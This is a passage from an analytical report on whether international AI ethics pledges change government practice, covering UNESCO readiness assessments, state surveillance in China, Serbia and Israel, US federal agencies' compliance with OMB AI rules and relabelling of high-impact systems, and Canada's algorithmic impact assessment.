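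Some of the questions are useful for studying state practice, such as whether the government tells people when AI profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services, whether the national AI strategy has a budget, and whether anyone has assessed its results. But none of the questionnaire's headings mentions surveillance or social scoring, although those on data protection and due process are closely related. The guidance also lets a team skip questions as long as it covers each category. A country could therefore produce a thorough report on skills, internet access and data laws that barely mentions police cameras.

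The figure of 70 counts assessments under way, so fewer than 70 are finished. Chile was the first country to publish a report, according to indicelatam.cl, the website of a Latin American AI index. Bangladesh's came out in November 2025, and Laos scheduled the launch of its own for January 2026. India launched one at its AI Impact Summit in 2026, while Kazakhstan only began its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). Even if all 70 countries had finished by late 2026, nearly two thirds of UNESCO's members would not have been assessed.

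Outside donors pay for most of this work. UNESCO lists projects in 15 countries funded by the Patrick McGovern Foundation, 24 funded by Japan and 18 funded by the European Commission, for a total of 57 if no country appears twice. Participation therefore depends partly on whom donors choose to fund, so it is a poor measure of how seriously a government takes the text.

The assessments do reveal weaknesses in government. Chile's found that ministries coordinated poorly on data and that officials knew too little about how the public sector governed technology. *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found fragmented institutions and no finished national strategy. A government with these problems may well be unable to assess a surveillance system properly, but it can still buy one because vendors sell complete packages and often install and maintain them.

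UNESCO's administration makes persistent follow-up harder. In *Review of management and administration*, a report for the United Nations' inspection unit, Goitsemang (2026) found that UNESCO had no central system for tracking its governing bodies' decisions and that this weakened accountability.

In September 2026 UNESCO and Saudi Arabia held a global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh. Before the forum, UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El Enany, said that countries were increasingly turning the principles into policies, strategies and institutions (Qatar News Agency, *UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global Efforts*, 2026). A country can add all three while its police continue to buy cameras. The head of the Saudi data and AI authority told the forum that countries should tailor policies to their own priorities and cultural contexts (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in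 Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026). Because nobody has defined the prohibition, this could let each government decide what counts as mass surveillance.

### Testing a pledge that everyone made

In November 2021 only three members of the United Nations, the United States, Israel and Liechtenstein, were outside UNESCO. They are a superpower, a country in a long armed conflict and a principality of about 40,000 people, so their conduct cannot show what the other 190 members would have done without the Recommendation.

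Researchers can compare each government's practice before and after 2021, but much else changed at the same time. Cameras and software became cheaper, and many governments had expanded their monitoring of citizens during the pandemic.

Researchers could also compare governments by how far they followed up. Those that volunteered for a Readiness Assessment may already have been more careful, which is a selection effect. But donors funded the assessments in waves, so researchers could compare countries in an early wave with countries that had volunteered and were still waiting. Suppose 20% of the early group bought a new facial recognition system over the next two years, against 30% of the waiting group. That gap would be more persuasive than one between volunteers and countries that never asked for an assessment, though donors may have picked the easiest countries first.

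New purchases, such as a contract from 2023, offer the most direct evidence because officials decided on them after the pledge. A camera network from 2018 may still be running because nobody has removed it. In tenders, buyers also describe what they want the system to do in more detail than officials usually give in public.

### Which governments use AI surveillance

The widest survey of state practice is Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2019). Feldstein searched news reports, company documents, government papers and research for evidence on 176 countries and found that at least 75 of them (43%) were using AI for surveillance. Of these, 64 used facial recognition, 56 used "smart city" platforms that combine cameras and sensors, and 52 used data-driven policing. The Chinese company Huawei supplied AI surveillance technology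 to at least 50 countries.

Just over half of the liberal democracies used such systems, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more technology, and their journalists and companies publish more about it, so these rates do not show that democracies abuse surveillance more.

Feldstein's 2022 update found AI or big-data surveillance in 97 of 179 countries, or 54%. It remains the best worldwide count, but it cannot show whether states follow the UNESCO clause. Its sources date from 2012 to 2022, most of them from before or shortly after the vote, and it keeps old systems on the list. Feldstein also deliberately did not separate lawful from unlawful uses, which matters because the clause does not forbid every use of facial recognition. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which documented misuse of AI in 35 countries, is more recent but does not count purchases.

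In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compiled records of international facial recognition deals. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import the technology from China, particularly in years when they faced domestic unrest. If fear of unrest drives these purchases, a voluntary text is unlikely to stop them, because governments will be least willing to give up practices that help keep them in power, as with torture.

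### China

Computer Weekly noted that China was among the states that adopted the Recommendation. China had issued its own AI ethics guidelines about two months earlier. It runs the world's best-known social credit system, which many foreigners imagine gives every citizen a single computer-generated score.

The real system is less unified and uses less AI. In a 2014 plan, the State Council told agencies to collect records of whether people and companies obeyed laws and kept contracts. Under the best-known penalty, courts can bar people who refuse to pay court judgments from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. China has never had a national score for individuals, but some cities have tried scoring residents. In Rongcheng, in Shandong province, residents started with 1,000 points and gained or lost points for their conduct. That was social scoring by most definitions, but officials and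 clerks did much of the work, so the UNESCO clause, which covers only AI, may not have applied.

China has since restricted parts of both social credit and facial recognition. The timing of these restrictions is relevant to whether the UNESCO text influenced them.

| In effect | Measure | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | State Council guidance on social credit | Agencies need a basis in law or official rules to blacklist or punish people |
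| August 2021 | Supreme People's Court interpretation on facial recognition | People can sue businesses that process their faces unlawfully |
| 1 November 2021 | Personal Information Protection Law | Identification cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and carry clear signs |
| June 2025 | Facial recognition rules from the internet regulator and police ministry | Organisations may not make a face scan the only way to verify identity when other methods would work; no devices in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms |

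The first three measures took effect before UNESCO's members voted on 23 November 2021, and they had domestic causes. Chinese lawyers and newspapers had criticised local governments for punishing trivial misconduct through social credit. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that required visitors to scan their faces, and partly won in 2020. The 2025 rules came after the vote but extend this earlier legislation.

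The restrictions fall mainly on businesses and on local officials who exceed their authority. The public-security exception leaves police with wide powers, and they show little sign of restraint. In July 2021 the government of Henan province invited bids for a system to track journalists, foreign students and other "people of concern" with 3,000 facial recognition cameras. Reuters reported in November 2021 that Neusoft had won the contract in September and had two months to finish. The work was therefore due at about the time China endorsed the clause. Reuters could not establish whether the system went into operation.

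Xinjiang is the clearest case of mass surveillance. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reverse-engineered a police app from the region and found that it flagged residents for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity, and that police then investigated some of them. In August 2022, nine months after the UNESCO vote, the United Nations human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang that described far-reaching surveillance of its Muslim minorities and said that abuses there might amount to crimes against humanity. Much of its evidence dates from 2017 to 2019, so it shows more about what China was doing when it adopted the clause than about what it did afterwards.

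Procurement records help explain why the Chinese government limited face scans where they annoyed consumers and embarrassed local authorities but kept them where they helped control dissent. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman matched Chinese government contracts with reports of local unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and the purchases reduced later protests. The data end before the UNESCO vote, but the vote gave officials no reason to worry less about protest.

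### Serbia

Serbia is a more promising place to look for an effect. Its institutions are weaker than those of most EU members, but it has active civil society groups, an independent data protection commissioner and a government that wants to join the EU. It resembles the partly democratic countries where Simmons found that the torture convention did the most good.

In early 2019 the interior minister and the police chief announced that Huawei would supply Belgrade with 1,000 cameras with facial and number-plate recognition. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, asked for the contracts and the legally required assessment of the risks to personal data. The data protection commissioner found that the ministry's assessment did not meet the law's requirements. Volunteers in a campaign called Thousands of Cameras mapped the cameras as they appeared on the streets.

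The police needed a clearer legal basis to use the cameras for biometric surveillance. The ministry tried to create one with a draft police law in 2021, but withdrew the draft that September after protests from Serbian and European groups. It published another draft in December 2022 and withdrew it within weeks.

These two attempts make a useful comparison because UNESCO's members adopted the surveillance clause after the first and before the second. Both ended in withdrawal. Campaigners had already stopped the first bill with data protection law, European human rights standards and public pressure. The clause may have given them an extra argument in 2022, but they did not need it to win. The government's own ethical guidelines for AI, which drew on the UNESCO Recommendation, came in early 2023, after both withdrawals.

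The victory was partial because the cameras stayed up and a later government could propose the withdrawn bill again. Officials said they were not using the facial recognition function, but outsiders could not easily check this claim.

Parliament passed the Social Card law in February 2021, and the welfare register it created began operating in March 2022, four months after the UNESCO vote. The register gathers data on benefit claimants and their relatives from several government databases and alerts social workers to changes that might affect a person's entitlement. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) found that wrong or outdated data had caused people to lose their benefits, and that Roma and people with disabilities were especially at risk. The register does not give people a general score, so the UNESCO clause may not cover it. But if the register counts as AI, the Recommendation's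 provisions on assessing systems, explaining decisions and correcting mistakes clearly apply to it.

The A11 Initiative, a Serbian group that works on economic and social rights, challenged the law before the Constitutional Court. It also asked to see the system's source code, which the ministry refused to release. When Amnesty published its report, the court had not ruled and the register was still running. By then, the ethical guidelines had been in place for most of a year.

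The Serbian government retreated on facial recognition but persisted with the welfare register, although the same international pledge applied to both. Facial recognition threatened everyone who walked through central Belgrade, including journalists, lawyers and opposition voters, and it needed a new law that opponents could fight in public. The welfare register mostly affected poor people, who had much to lose but little money or time for a campaign, and parliament had already passed its law. These differences explain the outcomes better than the ethics texts do. They also suggest that lawsuits will matter more for welfare systems, as they did in the Netherlands, because street protest against those systems is harder to organise.

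### States that leave UNESCO

If the Recommendation restrained its adopters, a state's conduct might change when it joined or left UNESCO. The United States withdrew at the end of 2018, rejoined in July 2023 and has given notice that it will leave again on 31 December 2026. Nicaragua, which was a member when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, is due to leave on the same day. Both are leaving over disputes unrelated to AI. Nicaragua objected to a press freedom prize for the newspaper *La Prensa*, while the Trump administration objected to UNESCO's cultural and social agenda and its admission of Palestine.

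American surveillance practice has not tracked the country's membership in UNESCO. In June 2021, when the country was outside UNESCO, the US Government Accountability Office reported that 20 of 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition systems. In 2025, when the country was a member again, immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to check people's faces against government databases. Federal rules on AI changed over these years as new presidents took office.

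Israel left UNESCO at the same time as the United States in 2018 and has not returned, so it never adopted the clause. Amnesty's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) documented Israeli soldiers using facial recognition at checkpoints in the West Bank city of Hebron to control Palestinians' movement. The practices it describes closely resemble what China, which did adopt the clause, has done in Xinjiang.

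## United States federal agencies: from principles to deadlines

The United States federal government has kept much the same rules for its own AI through three administrations, regardless of its relations with UNESCO. The rules began in 2020 as a list of principles, and by April 2026 they required agencies to put safeguards on their riskiest systems or stop using them. Agencies also had to publish lists of their systems, so outsiders can trace how the rules apply to each one.

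### From the OECD Principles to an executive order

The United States endorsed the OECD Principles in May 2019. In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which gave most civilian agencies nine principles for designing, buying and using AI. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) lists them: AI should be lawful; performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. Agencies also had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, the American version of an algorithm register, and plan how to fix any use that conflicted with the principles.

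There is little evidence that the first commitment produced the second. The two texts overlap on safety, transparency and accountability, and the White House presented the order as a signal to the world of American support for AI "underpinned by democratic values", a phrase close to the OECD's own. But Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, had already combined faster adoption with protection for privacy and civil liberties in February 2019, three months before the OECD's ministers met. American officials also helped to negotiate the OECD text, so either side could have influenced the other.

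Later rules refer to the executive order but not to the OECD. The current ones come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) cites as its basis two statutes and two executive orders, including 13960. So the American record can show whether a government carries out its own principles, but it is weak evidence about the effect of an international text.

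### What agencies had done by late 2022

In October and November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues searched for public evidence that agencies had carried out the two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The act required OMB to issue guidance on using AI and the government's personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists. The researchers split the three laws into 45 separate instructions and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague.

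Their summary puts the share they could verify as implemented at under 40%. The detailed count is lower, at 27%:

| Law | Instructions | Implemented | Could not verify | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

These counts match the percentages the paper gives for each law. The paper's text mentions 11 implemented instructions, but that number fits neither the percentages nor the total of 45.

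More than half of the instructions are in the "could not verify" column. These should not count as failures, because agencies may have done the work without publishing it. Missed deadlines are firmer evidence of failure. The AI in Government Act set four deadlines, and agencies missed all of them. OMB, for instance, had to issue its guidance to agencies by October 2021 but did so in March 2024.

Two duties applied to many agencies at once. One, under the 2019 order, required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan for regulating AI. Eighteen months after the deadline, only five of an estimated 41 agencies had done so. The total is an estimate because there was no official list of the agencies covered, and a request for one went unanswered. The Department of Energy wrote only "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 relevant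 statutes and four planned regulations. The plans concerned private companies' AI, so a missing plan is weak evidence of how an agency handled its own.

The inventories are more relevant to state practice. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 (76%) had not published an inventory, though some may have had no AI to list. Lawrence and colleagues therefore looked separately at 49 that an earlier study had found were using AI. Of these, 23 (47%) had no inventory eight months after the due date.

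The published inventories had gaps too. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, uses the Traveler Verification Service to match travellers' faces. The system was missing from the department's inventory, even though the agency had built a public website about the technology and published six privacy assessments of it.

### Incapacity, unwillingness or low priority

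Lawrence and colleagues attribute most of this to a lack of capacity. They argue that agencies were short of technical staff and committed leaders, and that vague orders made matters worse by leaving each agency to work out whether it was covered and what counted as AI. Fewer than 2% of new machine-learning PhDs took government jobs in 2020, while 60% went into industry. Agency size also mattered. Among agencies with more than 400 employees, 62% had no inventory, and the same data imply that 90 of the 95 smaller agencies had none.

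A lack of capacity would produce that pattern, although small agencies are also less likely to use AI. But an inventory is the easy part of the order, especially for an agency that has already published six reports on its face matching.

Later events also count against incapacity as the main cause. The researchers released their findings in December 2022, and by August 2023 eight more agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, had published an inventory or an explanation. They could hardly have rebuilt their workforces in eight months, but they had received unwelcome publicity. All but one of the agencies known to have published late inventories were subject to a law that gives OMB extra authority over their finances, which suggests pressure from the White House helped.

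Low priority explains this better than inability or deliberate refusal. Lawrence and colleagues consider several possible reasons for the low priority. Trump signed the 2020 order after losing the election, so officials may have expected it to lapse. Agencies also tend to neglect tasks far from their main work and do the ones that help them. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 AI projects, mostly in scientific research, and may have done so to attract the AI funding it later received.

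One clearer sign of unwillingness comes from the Department of Homeland Security. An inspector general's audit found that the department had omitted 66 AI uses from its public list without formal justification, even though they were on its internal list, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The department may have had good reasons to keep some of them secret.

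### Better paperwork in 2024

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as M-24-10, was OMB's first full set of rules. It gave each agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish a compliance plan. Agencies also had to identify which of their systems affected people's rights or safety and apply minimum safeguards to those systems.

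That October, a second Stanford team (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* that 30 of the 35 largest agencies (86%) had published a compliance plan or a statement that they used no AI. In 2022, the figure for regulatory plans was 12%. The two figures cover different documents and agencies, but the improvement is too large to be explained by those differences.

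Money does not seem to have been the cause. According to Wang and colleagues, 65% of agencies requested no specific funding for AI in their 2025 budgets. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office, excluding the Department of Defense, which requested $435 million. Of the publicly named officers, 89% already held another senior post, such as chief information officer. But the instructions had become much clearer, because OMB had specified who had to comply and by when, and had supplied a template. This supports the earlier diagnosis that vague orders were a problem and weakens the claim that scarce resources were too, at least for producing documents.

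The plans' contents were less impressive than their publication rate. Of 42 agencies that filed full plans, 25 reported internal guidance on generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards and oversight for it, and 9 explained how those safeguards worked. The researchers concluded from anonymous interviews with some agencies' AI chiefs that tight reporting deadlines risked "fueling a culture of compliance theater", according to FedScoop's *Stanford report*.

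The improvement did not last. The next compliance plans were due on 30 September 2025, the day before a long government shutdown began. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found neither a plan nor the accompanying AI strategy for nine of the 24 or so largest agencies. The Department of Energy did publish, but it described its obstacles in almost the same words as the year before.

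Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies and told 15 to correct theirs. In a separate audit of Homeland Security, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses on the department's list was not AI. By February 2026 the department's inventory contained all the required information, EconoTimes reports. This is progress in record-keeping, but the audit did not examine whether the systems gave accurate results.

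### What survived the change of president

In April 2025, after President Trump had cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI, OMB replaced the Biden-era memo with a new one, M-25-21. The new memo kept most of the old requirements, including chief AI officers, governance boards, compliance plans, yearly inventories and minimum safeguards for risky systems. These would have been hard to drop because the AI in Government Act requires OMB to issue such guidance, and a 2022 law requires the inventories. The nine principles also came from Trump's first term.

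According to EconoTimes, OMB's new memo does not repeat the 2024 requirement that agencies check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, but impact assessments must still cover data on groups that discrimination law protects. OMB also merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services.

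Before an agency can use a high-impact system, OMB requires it to test the system and complete an impact assessment. A colleague who did not help to build the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign it to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency has five further duties:

- to monitor its performance and any harm to privacy or civil rights;
- to train the people who operate it;
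- to provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- to give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- to let users and the public send feedback.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this, and they had to "safely discontinue" any system that did not comply by then. The Biden administration had originally set the deadline for December 2024, so most agencies had known about the basic safeguards for two years.

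An agency can also legally avoid these duties. The safeguards do not apply to small, short pilots, although agencies should follow them "where practicable". A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Above all, an agency can decide that a system is not high-impact. OMB lists uses it presumes are high-impact, including face recognition by police, immigration risk scores and fraud detection in public services, but officials can rebut the presumption in writing.

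Suppose an agency uses a model to flag loan applications for possible fraud. An official writes that staff treat the flag as one consideration among several, so it is not a principal basis for any decision. The agency then owes applicants none of the safeguards, even though neither the software nor its use has changed. OMB anticipated part of this argument and specified that a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but it left each agency to judge its own systems.

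People outside government cannot easily challenge that judgement. OMB states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so an applicant the software wrongly flagged cannot sue to enforce it. Any enforcement must come from OMB, inspectors general, Congress or the press.

### Buying AI

Both administrations issued a separate memo on buying AI. The title of Biden's October 2024 memo included the phrase "responsible acquisition", which became "efficient acquisition" in its April 2025 replacement. The 2025 memo on AI use also advises agencies to keep the rights to their data, avoid dependence on a single vendor and stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission. It mostly "encourages" them to track how well the AI they buy performs.

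There is little evidence that the new rules have changed contracts. In IAPP's *How the U.S. DOJ has revamped its AI procurement process*, Justice Department officials describe buying as more collaborative and flexible under the rules. But they are describing their own work, and flexibility for the buyer doesn't necessarily protect the public. Prices have changed. FedScoop reports that leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to offer agencies their models for $1 or less for a year. These prices make it easier to start using AI, but no one has counted how many contracts give agencies access to test results, or how many products agencies have turned down because of the rules.

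One large purchase suggests that AI assessment can come after a contract is signed. In September 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of Homeland Security, awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services $125 million for services that could monitor a million people. Asked about the department's AI rules, a spokesperson told FedScoop that ICE "will assess" any AI the contractor uses (*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, 2026). Having already signed the contract, ICE had less power to demand changes.

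### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies were reporting far more uses of AI by the time the deadline arrived. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found a fivefold increase between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 uses across 41 agencies. Brookings acknowledges that some of the increase comes from clearer reporting rules, and NASA's list alone grew enormously. Most of the entries were still in development or on trial. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, according to Government Executive (2026).

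For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their old and new inventories. The responses fall into three groups: an agency might change its practice by adding safeguards or withdrawing a system, relabel a system so that the rule no longer applied, or publish nothing.

| Agency | What it did around the deadline | Response |
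|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Documented safeguards for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development | Change |
| Labor | Documented safeguards for its one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any that fell short | Change |
| State | Retired one pilot; its two other high-impact uses lacked information on appeals | Partial change |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review | Partial change |
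| Energy | Changed both its deployed high-impact uses to "not high-impact" | Relabelling |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Changed a records system to "not high-impact"; another deployed use did not yet meet every requirement | Relabelling |
| Homeland Security; Justice; Health and Human Services; Commerce; Transportation | Posted no update | Silence |

Veterans Affairs has the strongest record. Its systems include tools that help doctors read colonoscopies and breast scans, and it withdrew four of 94 systems (about 4%). The withdrawals suggest that the department did more than fill in forms, but it completed the forms itself, and neither the reasons for the withdrawals nor the test results are public. Labor's claim is harder to check because its previous inventory did not give risk levels.

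Some agencies had nothing to report because they had never labelled a system high-impact. One was the Small Business Administration, which runs federal loan programmes. Six months later, its inspector general told it to classify high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The General Services Administration reported that it had not needed to end any use, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk.

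Agencies that published no update may still have acted, but some of them had a lot left to do. Before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*. Other parts of the Justice Department were in a similar position. To follow the rule, the FBI had to finish nine assessments within weeks or switch systems off. Without an update, the public could not tell which, if either, it had done. Homeland Security had been under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which hindered paperwork, but it had continued to use its high-impact systems.

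The silent group includes both police and civilian agencies, and a wish to hide something may not explain every case. Health and Human Services, which had published the most thorough plan in 2022, also missed the deadline. It reported 447 active uses for 2025, more than any other agency, so it may have had too many to finish in time.

### Relabelling as a form of decoupling

An agency can improve its compliance figures by relabelling systems. If a department has ten high-impact systems and six have the required safeguards, its compliance rate is 60%. If it relabels the other four as not high-impact, it reports 100%. Officials have broken no rule, and the four systems run as before. In Meyer and Rowan's account, decoupling depends on weak inspection, but here inspection can be quite thorough because the agency has already removed the systems that lack safeguards from the list.

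But relabelling a system is evidence of decoupling only if the original label was right. Energy's two systems were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An assistant that drafts emails is probably not the principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, so the first classification may have been overcautious. The EPA relabelled only one of its two systems, and its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) shows a further revision on 4 May. It seems more likely that the agency was still working through the task than trying to avoid it.

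Three kinds of evidence help show whether an agency is reclassifying systems to correct mistakes or to evade safeguards. An honest reviewer will sometimes move systems into the stricter category as well as out of it. The agency should have a written reason, which OMB requires it to summarise publicly. It should also keep its earlier safeguard records, since relabelling a system does not undo past testing.

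Homeland Security relied on the exemption long before the deadline. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers find people by extracting addresses from records such as warrants. The department reasons that ELITE only produces addresses and that officers decide what to do with them.

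Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. She works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration. Her objection has force, because a list of addresses can determine whose door officers knock on even if an officer approves every name. OMB refused to treat human oversight as an automatic exemption for the same reason. But an officer who used to search the same warrants by hand would have reached many of the same doors. Settling the matter would require data on how often officers reject the tool's leads, which the inventory does not include.

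### Homeland Security after the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July 2026, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found both real changes and relabelling.

ICE retired two high-impact tools. One was the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The other had scored job applicants' résumés only since January. These are the most consequential US withdrawals on record, but the rule may not have caused them. The Hurricane Score may have worked badly, and journalists had already reported that a faulty résumé tool had sent ICE recruits to offices without training.

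The department also moved one system, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool, into the high-impact category. It explained downgrading a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud by describing it as an advanced search function.

Other entries fail the tests for an honest correction. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had previously filled in. ICE moved its licence-plate reader, which had been operational since September 2025, back to "pilot", exempting it from the safeguards, and deleted its safeguard information too. This change has the same effect as relabelling the system, but OMB's exemption covers only pilots of limited scale and duration.

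Mobile Fortify, the face-matching app that immigration officers use on the street, shows that a completed form can reveal little. By January officers had used the app for eight months, but ICE had not finished an impact assessment for it or set up a fail-safe, monitoring or an appeal process. By June the department had entered "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", EconoTimes reports, but the department published no results or error rate. According to the same entry, ICE does not test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection runs. If the new monitoring has never led ICE to correct a mistaken match, this is means-ends decoupling, in which an agency carries out a policy without achieving the policy's purpose.

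OMB required agencies to switch off non-compliant systems on 3 April. Mobile Fortify was still listed as deployed in June, and no public record shows that OMB penalised any agency for missing the date. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Their conclusion is compatible with GAO's February finding, because GAO checked whether the required entries were present, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether a reader could judge the risks from them. Descriptions in the federal inventories are typically one sentence long, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026).

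### Looser rules since the deadline

Since the summer, officials have begun to change the rules as well as how individual systems are labeled. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). However, OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes "pre-employment screening". ICE had put its résumé tool in that category before retiring it, but an agency that bought the same tool now could cite the advice to avoid the safeguards. The memo can thus extend across the government what Energy and the EPA did one system at a time.

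A revised Homeland Security directive took effect in September. It keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance, but the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans. FedScoop quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objecting that a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot lawfully use them to cancel OMB's safeguards. Agencies have rarely used the waivers already available to them. In April, the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in force, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos. Few officials need to sign a waiver and report it to OMB, because relabelling is so easy.

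The Agriculture Department offers the best recent evidence for incapacity. Its inspector general found in 2026 that it had no reliable process for keeping its inventory and had not met the April requirements. In October, one of its technology officials said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The department may well lack the people to review what its software produces, but the administration that required human oversight in April 2025 also cut the staff who would have to provide it.

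## Canada and the United Kingdom: duties to assess and disclose government algorithms

American agencies must list their AI systems and put safeguards on the riskiest ones. Canada and the United Kingdom, which have similar civil services and endorsed the OECD Principles on the same day in May 2019, each started with one of these two parts. Canada requires departments to assess an automated system before they use it, while Britain requires them to publish a description of it.

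Neither rule is good evidence that the OECD text changed anything. Canada's took effect in April 2019, a month before the OECD's ministers met, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Britain's grew out of a 2020 report on biased algorithms by a government advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The rules are more useful for testing whether officials carry out a principle once it becomes an administrative duty, and whether this changes the systems.

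### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any tool that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a visa or refusing a benefit.

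Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this broad definition covers a system that only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. A Canadian department therefore can't argue, as the US Department of Homeland Security did about its address-finding tool, that a system falls outside the safeguards because officers decide what to do with its output.

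The department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before launch. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data and the effects on people account for 107 of the 169 risk points. The other risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

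If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the 77 available points (62 or more), the department deducts 15% from its risk score. It then divides the result by 169 to find the impact level. The bottom quarter of the scale is Level I (little or no impact), the second is Level II (moderate), the third is Level III (high) and the top is Level IV (very high).

Because the deduction is all or nothing, a single mitigation point can change a system's level. A system with 48 risk points, or 28% of the maximum, is at Level II if it has 61 mitigation points. One more mitigation point lowers its score to 40.8, or 24%, and moves it to Level I, where the department no longer needs an outside review.

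The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a team that has not investigated a danger gets a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found it.

The directive's 2023 version attaches these requirements to the four levels:

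| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, with published findings | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
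| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A department can either consult experts or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The experts may be academics, officials from other public bodies, or a contractor that the department pays. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends consulting people from affected groups where possible.

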